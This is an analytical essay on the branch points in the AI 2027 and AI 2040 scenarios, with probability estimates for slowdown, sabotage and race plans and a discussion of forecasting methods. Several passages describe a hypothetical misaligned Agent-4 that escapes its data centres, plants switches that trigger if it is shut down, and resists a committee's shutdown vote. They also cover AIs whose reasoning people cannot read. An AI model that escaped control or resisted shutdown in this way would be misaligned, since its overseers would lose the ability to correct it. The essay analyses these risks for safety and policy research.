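Whether people can read the AIs' reasoning could matter even more than the committee's October vote, and companies could settle that through a technical choice in the spring, before the committee exists. The shared storyline assumes that by April 2027 OpenBrain's AIs think in long strings of numbers, which carry more information than words but which people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

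Besides the vote, the most plausible political turning point is China's offer in November. A pause that both countries could verify would remove the fear of losing the race, which was the best argument for continuing. The pause would come late, because Agent-5 is already at work inside the company, but at that point in the story people still have a chance of regaining control.

The committee also needs luck to get a vote at all. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4. If, for example, the researchers had a one-in-four chance of catching it, and a vote to slow down would then add 0.2 to the chance of a good outcome, a promise made a year earlier to slow down if they catch it would add only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Doubling their chance of catching it would double the value of that promise. A story that branches only after the discovery leaves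 out this earlier opportunity to improve detection.

### Harms's objection to the slowdown

In a MIRI essay, Max Harms argues that only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending is full of miracles. One of his reasons is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape from its data centres as a precaution and to set up switches that would take effect if the company turned it off. He thinks several countries might gladly host it in return for its help.

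If Agent-4 can copy itself elsewhere before the vote, the committee has no real choice, because it can vote to restrict Agent-4 but can't enforce the restriction. When a reader raised a similar objection, one of the scenario's writers called it the best the team had received. The writer answered that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, that escaping would risk exposure, and that the committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Players in the team's exercises had not tried the tactics the reader described.

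The answer shows that the slowdown could work, but it depends on keeping a secret from the system that guards the company's network. The writer also accepted that the objection may only be a reason to think the slowdown ending is less likely. An Agent-4 that talked the committee out of slowing down would produce something like the race ending.

Harms also doubts that a company or country can slow down alone. If either America or China stops and goes back to older models, he expects the other to overtake it. If both stop, he expects people who want to go faster to take the models to other countries. He thinks that only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

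None of this makes him favour racing. He calls slowing down and cooperating urgent, so he and Kokotajlo's team agree about which option is better. They probably disagree about how much the vote would achieve. Call *a* the chance that slowing down produces an aligned AI in time, *b* the chance that everything else then goes well enough, and *c* the chance of a good outcome after a vote to race. The effect of the vote is

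*a* × *b* − *c*,

if there is no other route to a good outcome after slowing down. With invented figures, an optimist might set *a* and *b* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.01, for an effect of 0.35. A pessimist might set *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.01, for an effect of 0.01. Both would vote to slow down. But the pessimist would have good reason to spend most of their effort on some other decision, such as an international agreement.

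Kokotajlo's team tried to write an ending like that. According to one of the writers, in that ending both countries' leading projects would stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment and sign a treaty to pause. Researchers would then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve the problem, and a large share of humanity would have some say in what the eventual AI should value. The team left this ending out because they could not make it feel realistic.

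That is a sensible decision for people who want to forecast accurately, but it means that the published endings leave out the path closest to what the team would want. It also means that whether an ending counts as "realistic" depends partly on how well someone can tell its story. A novelist in 1980 would have struggled to make readers believe that the Soviet leadership would soon let its republics leave. A treaty could be unlikely for good reasons, but the difficulty of writing a convincing story about it is weak evidence that it is.

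### Disputes about the shared storyline

How much OpenBrain would lose by slowing down depends on how close its competitors are. AI 2027 sets that gap long before the vote, by having the competitors start the story three to nine months behind. Harms thinks this gap is very wrong, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results, which keeps the leading companies close together.

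One of the scenario's writers replied to MIRI's essay and accepted part of the criticism. The writer now thought the race was closer than the story suggests, and said that the team's exercises treat the companies separately. But the writer still considered a single leader a reasonable guess, because one company might well pull a couple of months ahead again within a few years.

AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), explores a closer race. OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. The three-month delay in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending would therefore put both competitors ahead unless they slowed down too. The vote of OpenBrain's committee would bind only one of the three companies, so a decision that bound all three might matter more. In *AI 2027*, the President makes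 a similar decision only after the committee's vote, to recover the lead.

The new story also changes what happens when OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned. A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* said its two main assumptions were that Agent-4 resists and that the American government acts competently. The story works a little like the third version of the young man's life in *Blind Chance*. Because Agent-4 resists, a decision to shut it down might fail. Readers who know only the original two endings might think that discovering the misalignment and deciding to act on it is enough.

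*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects to the same assumptions on political grounds. It criticizes the story for removing all of OpenBrain's American competitors and for making Chinese AI misaligned in every version, while American AI at least has a chance of being aligned. Safety and American victory then always seem to require the same thing. On this reading, the lesson of the story is that it matters most who builds the first superintelligence.

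The objection holds for the slowdown ending. DeepCent stays in the race to avoid falling further behind, picks an alignment method that doesn't work, and ends up with an AI that betrays China. America then dominates a new world government. A reader can't tell from the scenario whether a good outcome needs an American lead or only an aligned AI, because the only good ending has both.

The race ending fits the objection less well. In it, the Chinese leader takes the danger seriously and offers to stop, but the American President refuses. The American company wins the race and everyone dies. The two endings suggest that winning the race is not enough, but neither shows whether the two countries could have stopped together.

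How much one vote matters also depends on how fast AI improves. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and slow construction and regulation could delay AI's effects on the economy. If both are serious, the change would take decades. Alexander disputes the first, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. He says about half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better methods.

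That figure makes the fast storyline easier to believe but doesn't prove it. Researchers found those better methods while their computing power for experiments was also growing, so they might have found fewer without that growth. Even in *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits Agent-4, and its vast amount of labour speeds up progress only about fifty times.

If the sceptics are right, any single vote will probably matter less than the one in the story. At OpenBrain's speed, the committee has about two months after its vote to correct it. The team thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. At a fifth of the speed, those two months would become ten, which would leave time for more evidence, more votes and perhaps an election. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the team's single most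 likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Other ways to arrange the endings

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published scenarios with ten endings spread over five storylines. CFG could therefore vary the background between storylines instead of putting every difference into a single pair of endings.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a good outcome in one storyline is 0.7 after one choice and 0.6 after the other, while in a second storyline it is 0.2 and 0.1. The choice adds 0.1 in each storyline, but being in the first storyline adds 0.5. A reader who has both pairs of endings can see that the storyline matters more than the choice. A reader who has only the better ending of the first storyline and the worse ending of the second would see a gap of 0.6 and might attribute all of it to the choice. Comparing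 the pairs works only if the endings within each pair differ in nothing except the choice and its effects.

Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, drew a question map instead. It starts from the present and leads through six questions to ten kinds of future:

- **Do we reach superintelligence?** Progress might instead stall and leave AIs that are still worse than people at some things.
- **Do we solve alignment?** People may or may not be able to give an AI their own values.
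- **What kind of alignment?** The AI might follow its operator's intentions or an impersonal system of values.
- **How dangerous is an unaligned superintelligence?** It might destroy humanity, or care just enough to leave people alone.
- **How many superintelligences are there?** There might be one, a few or many.
- **If there is no superintelligence, does AI still automate almost all jobs?**

Only the question about the kind of alignment is close to a choice node, because the builders could decide it if they knew how to achieve either kind. The first, fourth and last questions are mostly about facts that nobody knows yet. The number of superintelligences depends on many companies and governments, none of which can set it alone. Whether people solve alignment depends on how hard the problem is and how hard they try.

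Both endings of *AI 2027* fit on this map. The answer to the first question is yes in both, but the answer to the second differs. The race ending leads to "Classic Doom", in which an AI destroys humanity because it has other uses for the world. The slowdown ending is closest to "The World State", in which an AI that reliably obeys its operator takes over the world, and what happens next depends on the operator's character. Kokotajlo's team leaves the same question open about the committee.

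AI 2027 branches on a committee's vote, while Borretti's map branches at the same place on whether people are able to solve alignment. The map doesn't show that a committee could improve the odds by allowing more time, and the vote doesn't show that the extra time might be useless. A fuller diagram would put the vote first and the alignment question after it, with different odds following each choice. If slowing down raised the chance of solving alignment from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the vote would matter a great deal, but the chance of failure after the better choice would still be 0.7.

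Borretti does include one large political decision, an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The map labels it "Butlerian Jihad", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. It is one of the ten futures rather than one of the six questions, although governments would have to choose it. Borretti supports such an agreement but allows that it might fail, in which case the world goes "back to the start" and faces the same questions again. So governments would have to keep choosing the agreement after signing it.

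## How can the claims behind a branch point be written out?

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It also centres on an agreement that governments have to keep choosing. In the story, the United States has to choose in 2029 between several plans for dealing with AI. The main storyline follows the plan the team recommends, a slowdown that the United States and China agree on and verify. The team also estimated how well most of the plans would work, which writers of branching scenarios seldom do, so readers can examine the claims behind this branch point one at a time.

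### A procedure in five steps

The story about the river town and its flood wall is simple enough to show the procedure:

1. **Name the actor, the options and the date.** On 3 March the town council either orders a flood wall or votes it down.
2. **State the outcome so that it can be judged.** People can argue for ever about whether a town is "thriving". They can check whether four in five of the shops in the centre are open twenty years later.
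3. **List every difference between the endings.** For each one, note whether it follows from the choice. Dry streets follow from the wall, but a new railway station that appears only in the happy ending doesn't.
4. **Estimate the probabilities.** How likely is the council to choose each option, and how likely is the outcome if someone imposes each option?
5. **Move each lucky event into the other ending.** Give the railway station to the town without a wall, and see whether the town with the wall still does better.

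The probabilities come late because nobody can interpret a number before knowing exactly which options and which outcome it refers to.

### Who chooses in 2029?

The consultant Ryuta Hamamoto summarises the scenario and its supplements in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). The branch point has five options:

- **Plan A:** America and China agree to slow down, verify that both are complying, and make almost all AI research public.
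- **Plan B:** America sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the time it gains on safety.
- **Plan C:** the leading American company spends part of its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** the companies race at almost full speed.
- **Plan S:** governments halt the development of more capable AI indefinitely.

The actor is supposed to be the United States, but it can't carry out all of these plans alone. Plan A needs China to agree. Plan C, at least without regulation, is a company's decision. So the President can propose Plan A and can choose not to block Plan C, but neither choice guarantees that the plan happens.

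The list of options may also be incomplete. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* complained that the scenario leaves out a simple and popular option, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Plan B does include something close to a takeover, since the major laboratories merge into one project that the President ultimately controls. But Plan B doesn't show what a takeover alone would achieve, because it combines the merger with sabotage and a growing risk of war.

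### Recommendations and predictions

AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The team doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but does predict what would follow if they did. Writing "do" in a probability tree likewise separates what would follow from a choice from whether anyone will make it. This separation is useful because someone can accept the predictions while thinking that the plan has no chance of adoption.

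It is harder to apply to single events. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, explains that America "makes only good choices" in it, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to. Sorting some of the story's events by that rule gives:

| Event in the story | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| America proposes a deal in 2029 | Recommendation |
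| China accepts | Prediction |
| Inspectors can't trace about 1 per cent of sales of computing power | Prediction |
| The economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 | Prediction |
| The countries pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts | Recommendation for America, prediction for the others |
| Researchers have turned alignment into a science by 2038 | Prediction |

China's answer is the most important of these. If "carrying out Plan A" means that both countries carry it out, China's acceptance is part of what the team recommends, and the team doesn't have to estimate how likely it is. Under Alexander's rule, China's acceptance is a prediction, and a reader can ask for a probability. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the common objections to the scenario, including that it mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. Labeling each event as a prediction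 or a recommendation would answer most of that objection.

Alexander's rule also shows that the story imposes much more than one decision. The elections of 2032 and 2036 both fall within the story, and a president who signs a deal in 2029 can't bind whoever is in office in 2035. Suppose the plan needs eight more good American decisions after the first, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being made if all the earlier ones were. The probability of all eight is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The storyline therefore describes the effect of carrying out a policy well for eleven years. The 2029 decision alone has a smaller effect, because a later president might undo it.

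### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project writes policy proposals as stories to put them through a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". As *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains, someone who supports a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The team thinks most proposals for dealing with advanced AI would run into difficulties in this test, and that finding those difficulties can improve the proposals.

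In the Plan C chapter of *AI 2040*, for example, the President spends a year talking to companies, China and other governments about a deal, according to Hamamoto. The talks fail because China insists on checking for itself that America complies, and America won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Anyone writing that scene has to say who does the inspecting, a detail that a one-sentence proposal for "an international agreement on AI" can leave out.

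In Plan A each side admits the other's inspectors, so the writers have to work out what the inspectors would miss. In the story, about 1 per cent of computing power sales can't be traced at first, and satellite images later help find half of that. Alexander puts the untracked share at about 1.5 per cent. The team calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to turn that much computing power into a decisive advantage, which gives the deal a rough deadline that a list of policy principles wouldn't have produced.

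A scenario that passes the test shows only that a route exists, as does any path written backwards from a good ending. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected that a scenario locks in its assumptions and makes events look more coherent than they are. Skilled writers will get more proposals past the test. The same team left a treaty ending out of *AI 2027* because they couldn't make it feel realistic, and a year later built a scenario around one. The prospects for a treaty may have improved in that time, but the writers had also spent a year working out the details.

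AI Futures Project says scenario scrutiny is rare because people who test their own policy may find something embarrassing, while testing a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little gain. *AI 2040* partly shares this problem. Plan A gets a chapter for most years up to 2040 and many supplements, while the chapters on Plans C and D soon refer readers to the endings of *AI 2027*. A supporter of Plan S could reasonably ask to write that plan's chapter.

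### Which outcome?

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared the plans in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". Hamamoto reports that Lifland estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and its chance of leading to a "great future". For Plan A, the estimates are 72 per cent and 42 per cent. The 30-point difference is the chance that people avoid a takeover but still end up with something worse than a great future, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power.

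Avoiding a takeover is the easier of the two to judge, but the claim needs a date by which to judge it. Under Plan D, AI goes from automating programming to being capable of a takeover in about a year, so the answer might be known by 2031. Under Plan A this takes about six years, and AI development then pauses. A comparison in 2032 would be unfair because the risk of takeover would be over under Plan D but would have hardly begun under Plan A. A fair date would have to be well after 2040, when the Plan A story ends with people handing over so much to AIs that they could no longer shut them all down.

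Small changes in the wording of a claim also change the probability people give it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even under Plan A there is roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Lifland gives a takeover 28 per cent, about twice as much, but the two may disagree less than these figures suggest, because a takeover that leaves most people alive might not count as a total catastrophe.

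In the first version of his article, Hamamoto presented 42 per cent as the team's estimated chance of success, which he later corrected. The figure is the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A. The team estimated a 3 to 15 per cent chance that Plan A happens at all. If that chance is 10 per cent, the chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is 0.10 × 0.42, or about 4 per cent, a tenth of the figure Hamamoto first gave.

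### The estimates

Lifland's comparison splits Plan C in two. In C+ the government uses regulation at home to slow the companies down by at least two months, and in plain C the leading company slows down by at least a month without any such regulation. Hamamoto gives these figures, in per cent:

| Plan | No AI takeover | Great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 72 | 42 | 3–15 |
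| B, sabotage | 50 | 25 | 8–15 |
| C+, regulation at home | 45 | 25 | 8–25 |
| C, company slows down | 40 | 20 | 10–20 |
| D, race | 25 | 10 | 25–50 |

The two outcome figures are Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming that someone attempts it from early 2029. The last column is the range across five authors. The table gives no outcome estimates for Plan S, although the authors write that it might be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect Plan S, a complete halt, to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done by then.

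Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. According to the supplement, the specific figures are rough guesses and the recommendation doesn't depend on them.

A reader can use these numbers to calculate the effect of making one plan more likely at the expense of another. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47 percentage points. Moving it to Plan C instead raises that chance by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 points. Since 0.15 ÷ 0.47 is about 0.32, working towards Plan A does more to avoid a takeover if it can shift at least a third as much probability as the same effort towards Plan C. For a great future, the gains are 0.32 and 0.10 points, so the ratio is almost the same.

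Suppose a campaign could add one point to Plan C or half a point to Plan A. Plan A is the better target, by 0.235 to 0.15. If the campaign could add only a fifth of a point to Plan A, Plan C is better, by 0.15 to 0.094. The choice depends on how far a given effort would move each plan, which Lifland's table doesn't show, so Plan A's low odds and high chance of success can't settle it alone.

The gain from Plan A also depends on which plan loses probability. If a campaign for Plan A mostly wins over people who would otherwise have supported C+, each point of probability it shifts adds only 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27.

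The ratio of a third comes from Lifland's figures. He and his co-authors put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81 per cent, but they differ on the other plans. Kokotajlo's figures give about the same ratio as Lifland's. He puts the chance at 10 per cent under Plan D and about 30 per cent under Plan C, so Plan C gains 20 points over racing (Plan D) and Plan A gains 60 to 71. Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55 per cent under Plan D and about 80 per cent under Plan C, so Plan C gains 25 points and Plan A gains only 26, even with the highest estimate for Plan A. On Greenblatt's figures, effort on Plan A has to shift almost as much probability as effort on Plan C to be worth it.

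These comparisons are rough because the figures for Plan C come from the scenario and the others come from the supplement, and the two may use different assumptions. But the disagreement is large, and readers would not have seen it if the authors had published only their shared recommendation.

China's ability to refuse also changes the calculation. Suppose that Lifland's 72 per cent applies only once both countries have signed, that China accepts an American proposal half the time, and that a refusal leads to Plan D. Proposing Plan A then gives a chance of (0.5 × 0.72) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.485. The effect of the President's decision is 0.485 − 0.25 = 0.235, half the plan's effect of 0.47.

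### Moving the luck

A list of the differences between the Plan A and Plan D stories includes many that the choice of plan helps to produce, such as the time available for research and the number of companies at the frontier. It also includes at least one bundled difference, how hard alignment turns out to be. In the Plan A story, researchers master alignment within the decade, while the Plan D story leads to the race ending of *AI 2027*, where they fail.

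Lifland's totals already average over easy and hard versions of the problem. To see how much depends on it, suppose that alignment has a 25 per cent chance of being easy, and split the totals like this:

| | Alignment is easy (0.25) | Alignment is hard (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Plan D | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The split is invented, but its weighted averages match Lifland's figures. For Plan A, (0.25 × 0.90) + (0.75 × 0.66) = 0.72, and for Plan D, (0.25 × 0.70) + (0.75 × 0.10) = 0.25.

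A pair of stories that gives Plan A the easy problem and Plan D the hard one shows a gap of 0.80. If the luck is swapped, Plan A has a chance of 0.66 and Plan D has 0.70, so Plan D is slightly ahead. Concluding from this that the plan hardly matters would be just as wrong as believing in the gap of 0.80. When both endings have the same luck, Plan A is ahead by 0.20 if alignment is easy and by 0.56 if it is hard. Most of the value of slowing down comes from the cases where the problem is hard.

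A contrast can also fail this check. If Plan D had a chance of 0.88 when alignment is easy, and someone was nearly sure it is, the choice between the two plans would matter very little for avoiding a takeover, though it might still matter for who controls the AI.

The other big piece of luck in the story is that the American government carries out Plan A with unusual foresight. The same foresight in Plan C might mean a longer pause, a larger safety team and a company that listens when the team finds a problem. Those advantages would probably narrow the gap between the two plans, but Chinese companies would still be catching up during the pause, however competent the American government was.

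### Does work on one plan leave the others alone?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a campaign changes only how likely each plan is. It may also change how well the other plans would go. The full gain is roughly the sum of two parts:

- for every plan, the change in its probability × the chance of a good outcome under it
- for every plan, its probability × the change in the chance of a good outcome under it

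In October 2026 Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and the essay argues that some campaigners forget the second part. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander uses the name for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the alignment problem seriously should stop building advanced AI now, whether or not anyone else does. Alexander uses "Plan A" for everything that aims at a global pause, including Plan S, and "Plan C" for everything else, so "pause" and "no pause" are clearer names.

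He thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which people survive are ones without a pause. In those futures, it helps if the leading companies take alignment seriously and employ people who do. If the most careful employees have resigned and the most careful company has stopped, someone less careful will be in the lead. On this view, SURA at best makes a pause a little more likely, and it makes every future without one worse.

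Lifland's figures support the claim about where survival would come from. If Plan A, the best in the table, has a 10 per cent chance of happening and Plan D, the worst, has a 35 per cent chance, Plan A contributes 0.10 × 0.72 = 7.2 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. Plan D contributes more, 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75 points, because it is more likely to happen.

They also show that a small side effect could cancel out the gain from a successful campaign. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a pause from 10 to 12 per cent, entirely at the expense of racing. Each percentage point moved from racing to a pause adds 0.47 points to the chance of a good outcome, so the campaign gains 0.94 points. But there is still no pause in 88 per cent of futures. If the campaign lowers the chance of a good outcome in those futures by slightly more than one point, the gain disappears.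 If it raises that chance by one point, the gain nearly doubles. The argument therefore depends on whether the campaign helps or harms futures without a pause, and by how much, which nobody has measured.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but disputes the side effect. He thinks that most of the actions in question help in both kinds of future, if to different degrees, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even without a pause, though he isn't sure. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives a mechanism on Alexander's side. Safety measures cost a company time and money, so it can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power, and a leader that pauses alone loses both. (An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

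How much of its lead a company would lose by pausing depends on how large that lead is. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), from which *AI 2040* seems to take its lettered plans, describes a Plan C in which the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 argues that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is likely to have less than one month. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's review of its *AI 2027* predictions put the gap between leading laboratories at zero to two months. If those figures are right, the careful company has little lead to lose by stopping, and Decker's mechanism is weaker than it sounds. Alexander's point about careful employees doesn't depend on the lead in the same way, because a company's level of care can vary even if it has no lead.

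Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to how Alexander defines the option. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that stops its research on more capable AI, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else follows. Such a company would lose some time, but it would keep its people and could return to the race. "Stop unilaterally" can mean this or stopping for good, and one could easily have good side effects while the other has bad ones. Defining the options exactly would have shortened this dispute.

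Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks that building dangerous AI quickly because one's own side is the good one is a rule that makes the world worse when everyone follows it. In practice, if a careful company speeds up to gain a lead, its rivals have a reason to speed up too, so work on Plan C may make Plan D more likely. The side effects that worry Alexander can therefore occur in both directions.

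Alexander and his critics disagree less about which outcome is best. Pace (2026) quotes a reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* in which Alexander ranks a pause by everyone first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He also accepts that those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

The plans can also follow one another, which a single branch point with five options can't show. A month after publishing *AI 2040*, its team wrote that it may be good to start with regulation at home and then extend it to other countries. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now favours this order, partly because slowing American companies also slows the Chinese ones that build on their work. This makes Plan C+ a possible first step towards Plan A. If Plan C+ led to Plan A a quarter of the time, and the late start didn't make Plan A less likely to succeed, its chance of avoiding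 a takeover would rise from 0.45 to 0.45 + (0.25 × 0.27), or about 0.52, where 0.27 is the gap between the two plans. Each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan C+ would then raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.27 points instead of 0.20.

### Should a scenario carry probabilities at all?

Many scenario writers would refuse to estimate any of this. The best-known argument about it concerned climate scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The writers grouped them into four families according to how population, the economy and technology might develop. They left out new climate policies, treated all the scenarios as equally sound and gave none a probability. In 2001 the IPCC combined the scenarios with climate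 models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year. Warming of 1.4 degrees calls for very different policies than warming of 5.8 degrees, and a government can't decide how much to spend on avoiding the worst without some idea of how likely it is. If the experts give no probabilities, he argued, other people, who know less, will make up their own.

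Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can run the twenty-first century several times. A scenario also rests on many assumptions that depend on one another, so an analyst can't give each one separate odds and combine them as if they were independent. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' guesses would look like knowledge and hide how uncertain the future is.

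Schneider was right that readers will guess the odds themselves, and the easiest guess is that all scenarios are equally likely. Their estimates then depend on how many scenarios of each kind the writers included. If two of six scenarios end in severe warming, a reader who assumes equal odds will put its chance at a third. If the writers add two more versions of the severe scenarios, the estimate rises to a half without any new evidence about the climate. With Plans A, B, C+, C, D and S, equal odds would give each about 17 per cent, which is more than any of the five authors gives Plan A and well below what any of them gives Plan D.

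Grübler and Nakicenovic's position is strongest where the future depends on the reader. A president deciding whether to pursue Plan A shouldn't treat a 10 per cent chance of its adoption as a reason against it, since that number is partly a guess about what the president will do. Publishing low odds could even discourage people who would have made the plan more likely. The British government's GO-Science took a similar view in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its five scenarios leave out any British government action so that officials can use them to test policies. The scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, and the real future is expected to mix them, so giving them probabilities that add up to 1 would make no sense.

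The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. A writer who says a choice is pivotal has already made a claim about how likely the outcome is under each option, and leaving out the figures only makes that claim harder to check. The chance that someone will choose an option is a separate number. The person choosing doesn't need it, but an outsider deciding which plan to work for does.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry about false precision applies to both numbers. Brookings (2020), an American think tank, warns of anchoring, in which people base all their later estimates on their first. It lists anchoring among the biases that distort scenario work with or without probabilities, so leaving the numbers out does not prevent it. Lifland's 72 per cent could easily become an anchor, because a number is easier to remember than the warning next to it. Figures from several authors give readers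 more than one starting point. The estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10 to 55 per cent, and readers who have seen that range will find it hard to treat Lifland's 25 per cent as a measurement.

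## Can a claim about a pivotal decision be tested before the decision is made?

To check a claim about a pivotal decision beforehand, people can question forecasters, let traders bet on it, or run a model many times under different assumptions. Waiting won't show which of the estimates published with *AI 2040* are right, because the world will follow only one plan and nobody will see how the others would have gone.

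### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

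In an interview of about an hour, each person first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10 per cent likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The person chose the best one, supposed it had happened, and repeated the exercise for about 2050 and 2070. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events with a new forecast after each.

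The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. For example, they turned a worry about AI systems taking away people's rights into a list of thresholds for 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters gave one-minute estimates for all 75 questions, then spent about twenty minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts each rated part of the same shortlist.

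McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster should expect the answer to improve the final forecast. If *p* is the probability of extinction before learning the answer and *q* the probability afterwards, the distance between the two forecasts is

D = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

D is zero if the answer changes nothing. The value of information is the average of D over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. The researchers then divided this value by the highest value possible for that forecaster, the value of learning the final outcome. A score of 100 per cent would mean the answer removes all uncertainty about extinction.

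One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1 per cent and gave the event about frozen assets and lost votes a 0.5 per cent chance. If it happened, this person's forecast would jump to 10 per cent. If it didn't, the forecast would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, so that the average stayed at 0.1. The score works out as follows:

- "Yes" contributes 0.005 × 0.367 = 0.00183.
- "No" contributes 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00015.
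- The total is 0.00198, out of a possible 0.0079, or 25 per cent.

This one person pulled the group's average for the question up to 3.55 per cent. The other seven averaged only about 0.5 per cent.

Average scores for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum, were:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk (by 2050) | 6.34 | not asked |
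| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or free movement (by 2030) | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power (by 2050) | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| AI investment is high and the signs for safety are poor (by 2070) | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| Nobody has built an aligned AI with general abilities (by 2070) | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| An AI arms race with no single dominant power or company (by 2030) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
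| Restrictions on computing power | 0.13 | not asked |

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and visible harm would change their forecasts most. The experts averaged 17 per cent and gave more weight to whether alignment had worked. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions from forecasting websites, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.025). The ranking of individual questions is much less certain, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant and views changed quickly. When seven of the superforecasters returned to the subject in early 2024, two had raised their forecasts of extinction about fourfold.

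Nearly all the high-scoring questions concern signposts rather than decisions. The top one includes a decision of sorts, since it requires both a disaster and an ineffective response. Its score doesn't separate alarm about the deaths from alarm about the response. Testing a branching scenario would require separate questions about the disaster and about what governments do afterwards.

### What a low score means

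Both groups gave the arms race question nearly a 40 per cent chance of resolving as "yes", but it scored poorly with both because the answer would hardly have changed anyone's forecast. That should concern a writer who puts the branching point at the start of an arms race, even if the question fits such a scenario only loosely. It could resolve as "yes" through high government spending in America and China with little research collaboration, or through very high private investment with no dominant company.

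A decision can also score poorly because its outcome is easy to predict. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.185 to 0.38 if the laboratory slows down. If a fair coin decides whether it slows down, the decision scores about 4 per cent. If the laboratory has only a 2 per cent chance of slowing down, whatever the facts, the score falls to about 0.4 per cent. Slowing down still about doubles the chance of a good outcome, but an observer learns almost nothing from the likely news that the laboratory is racing.

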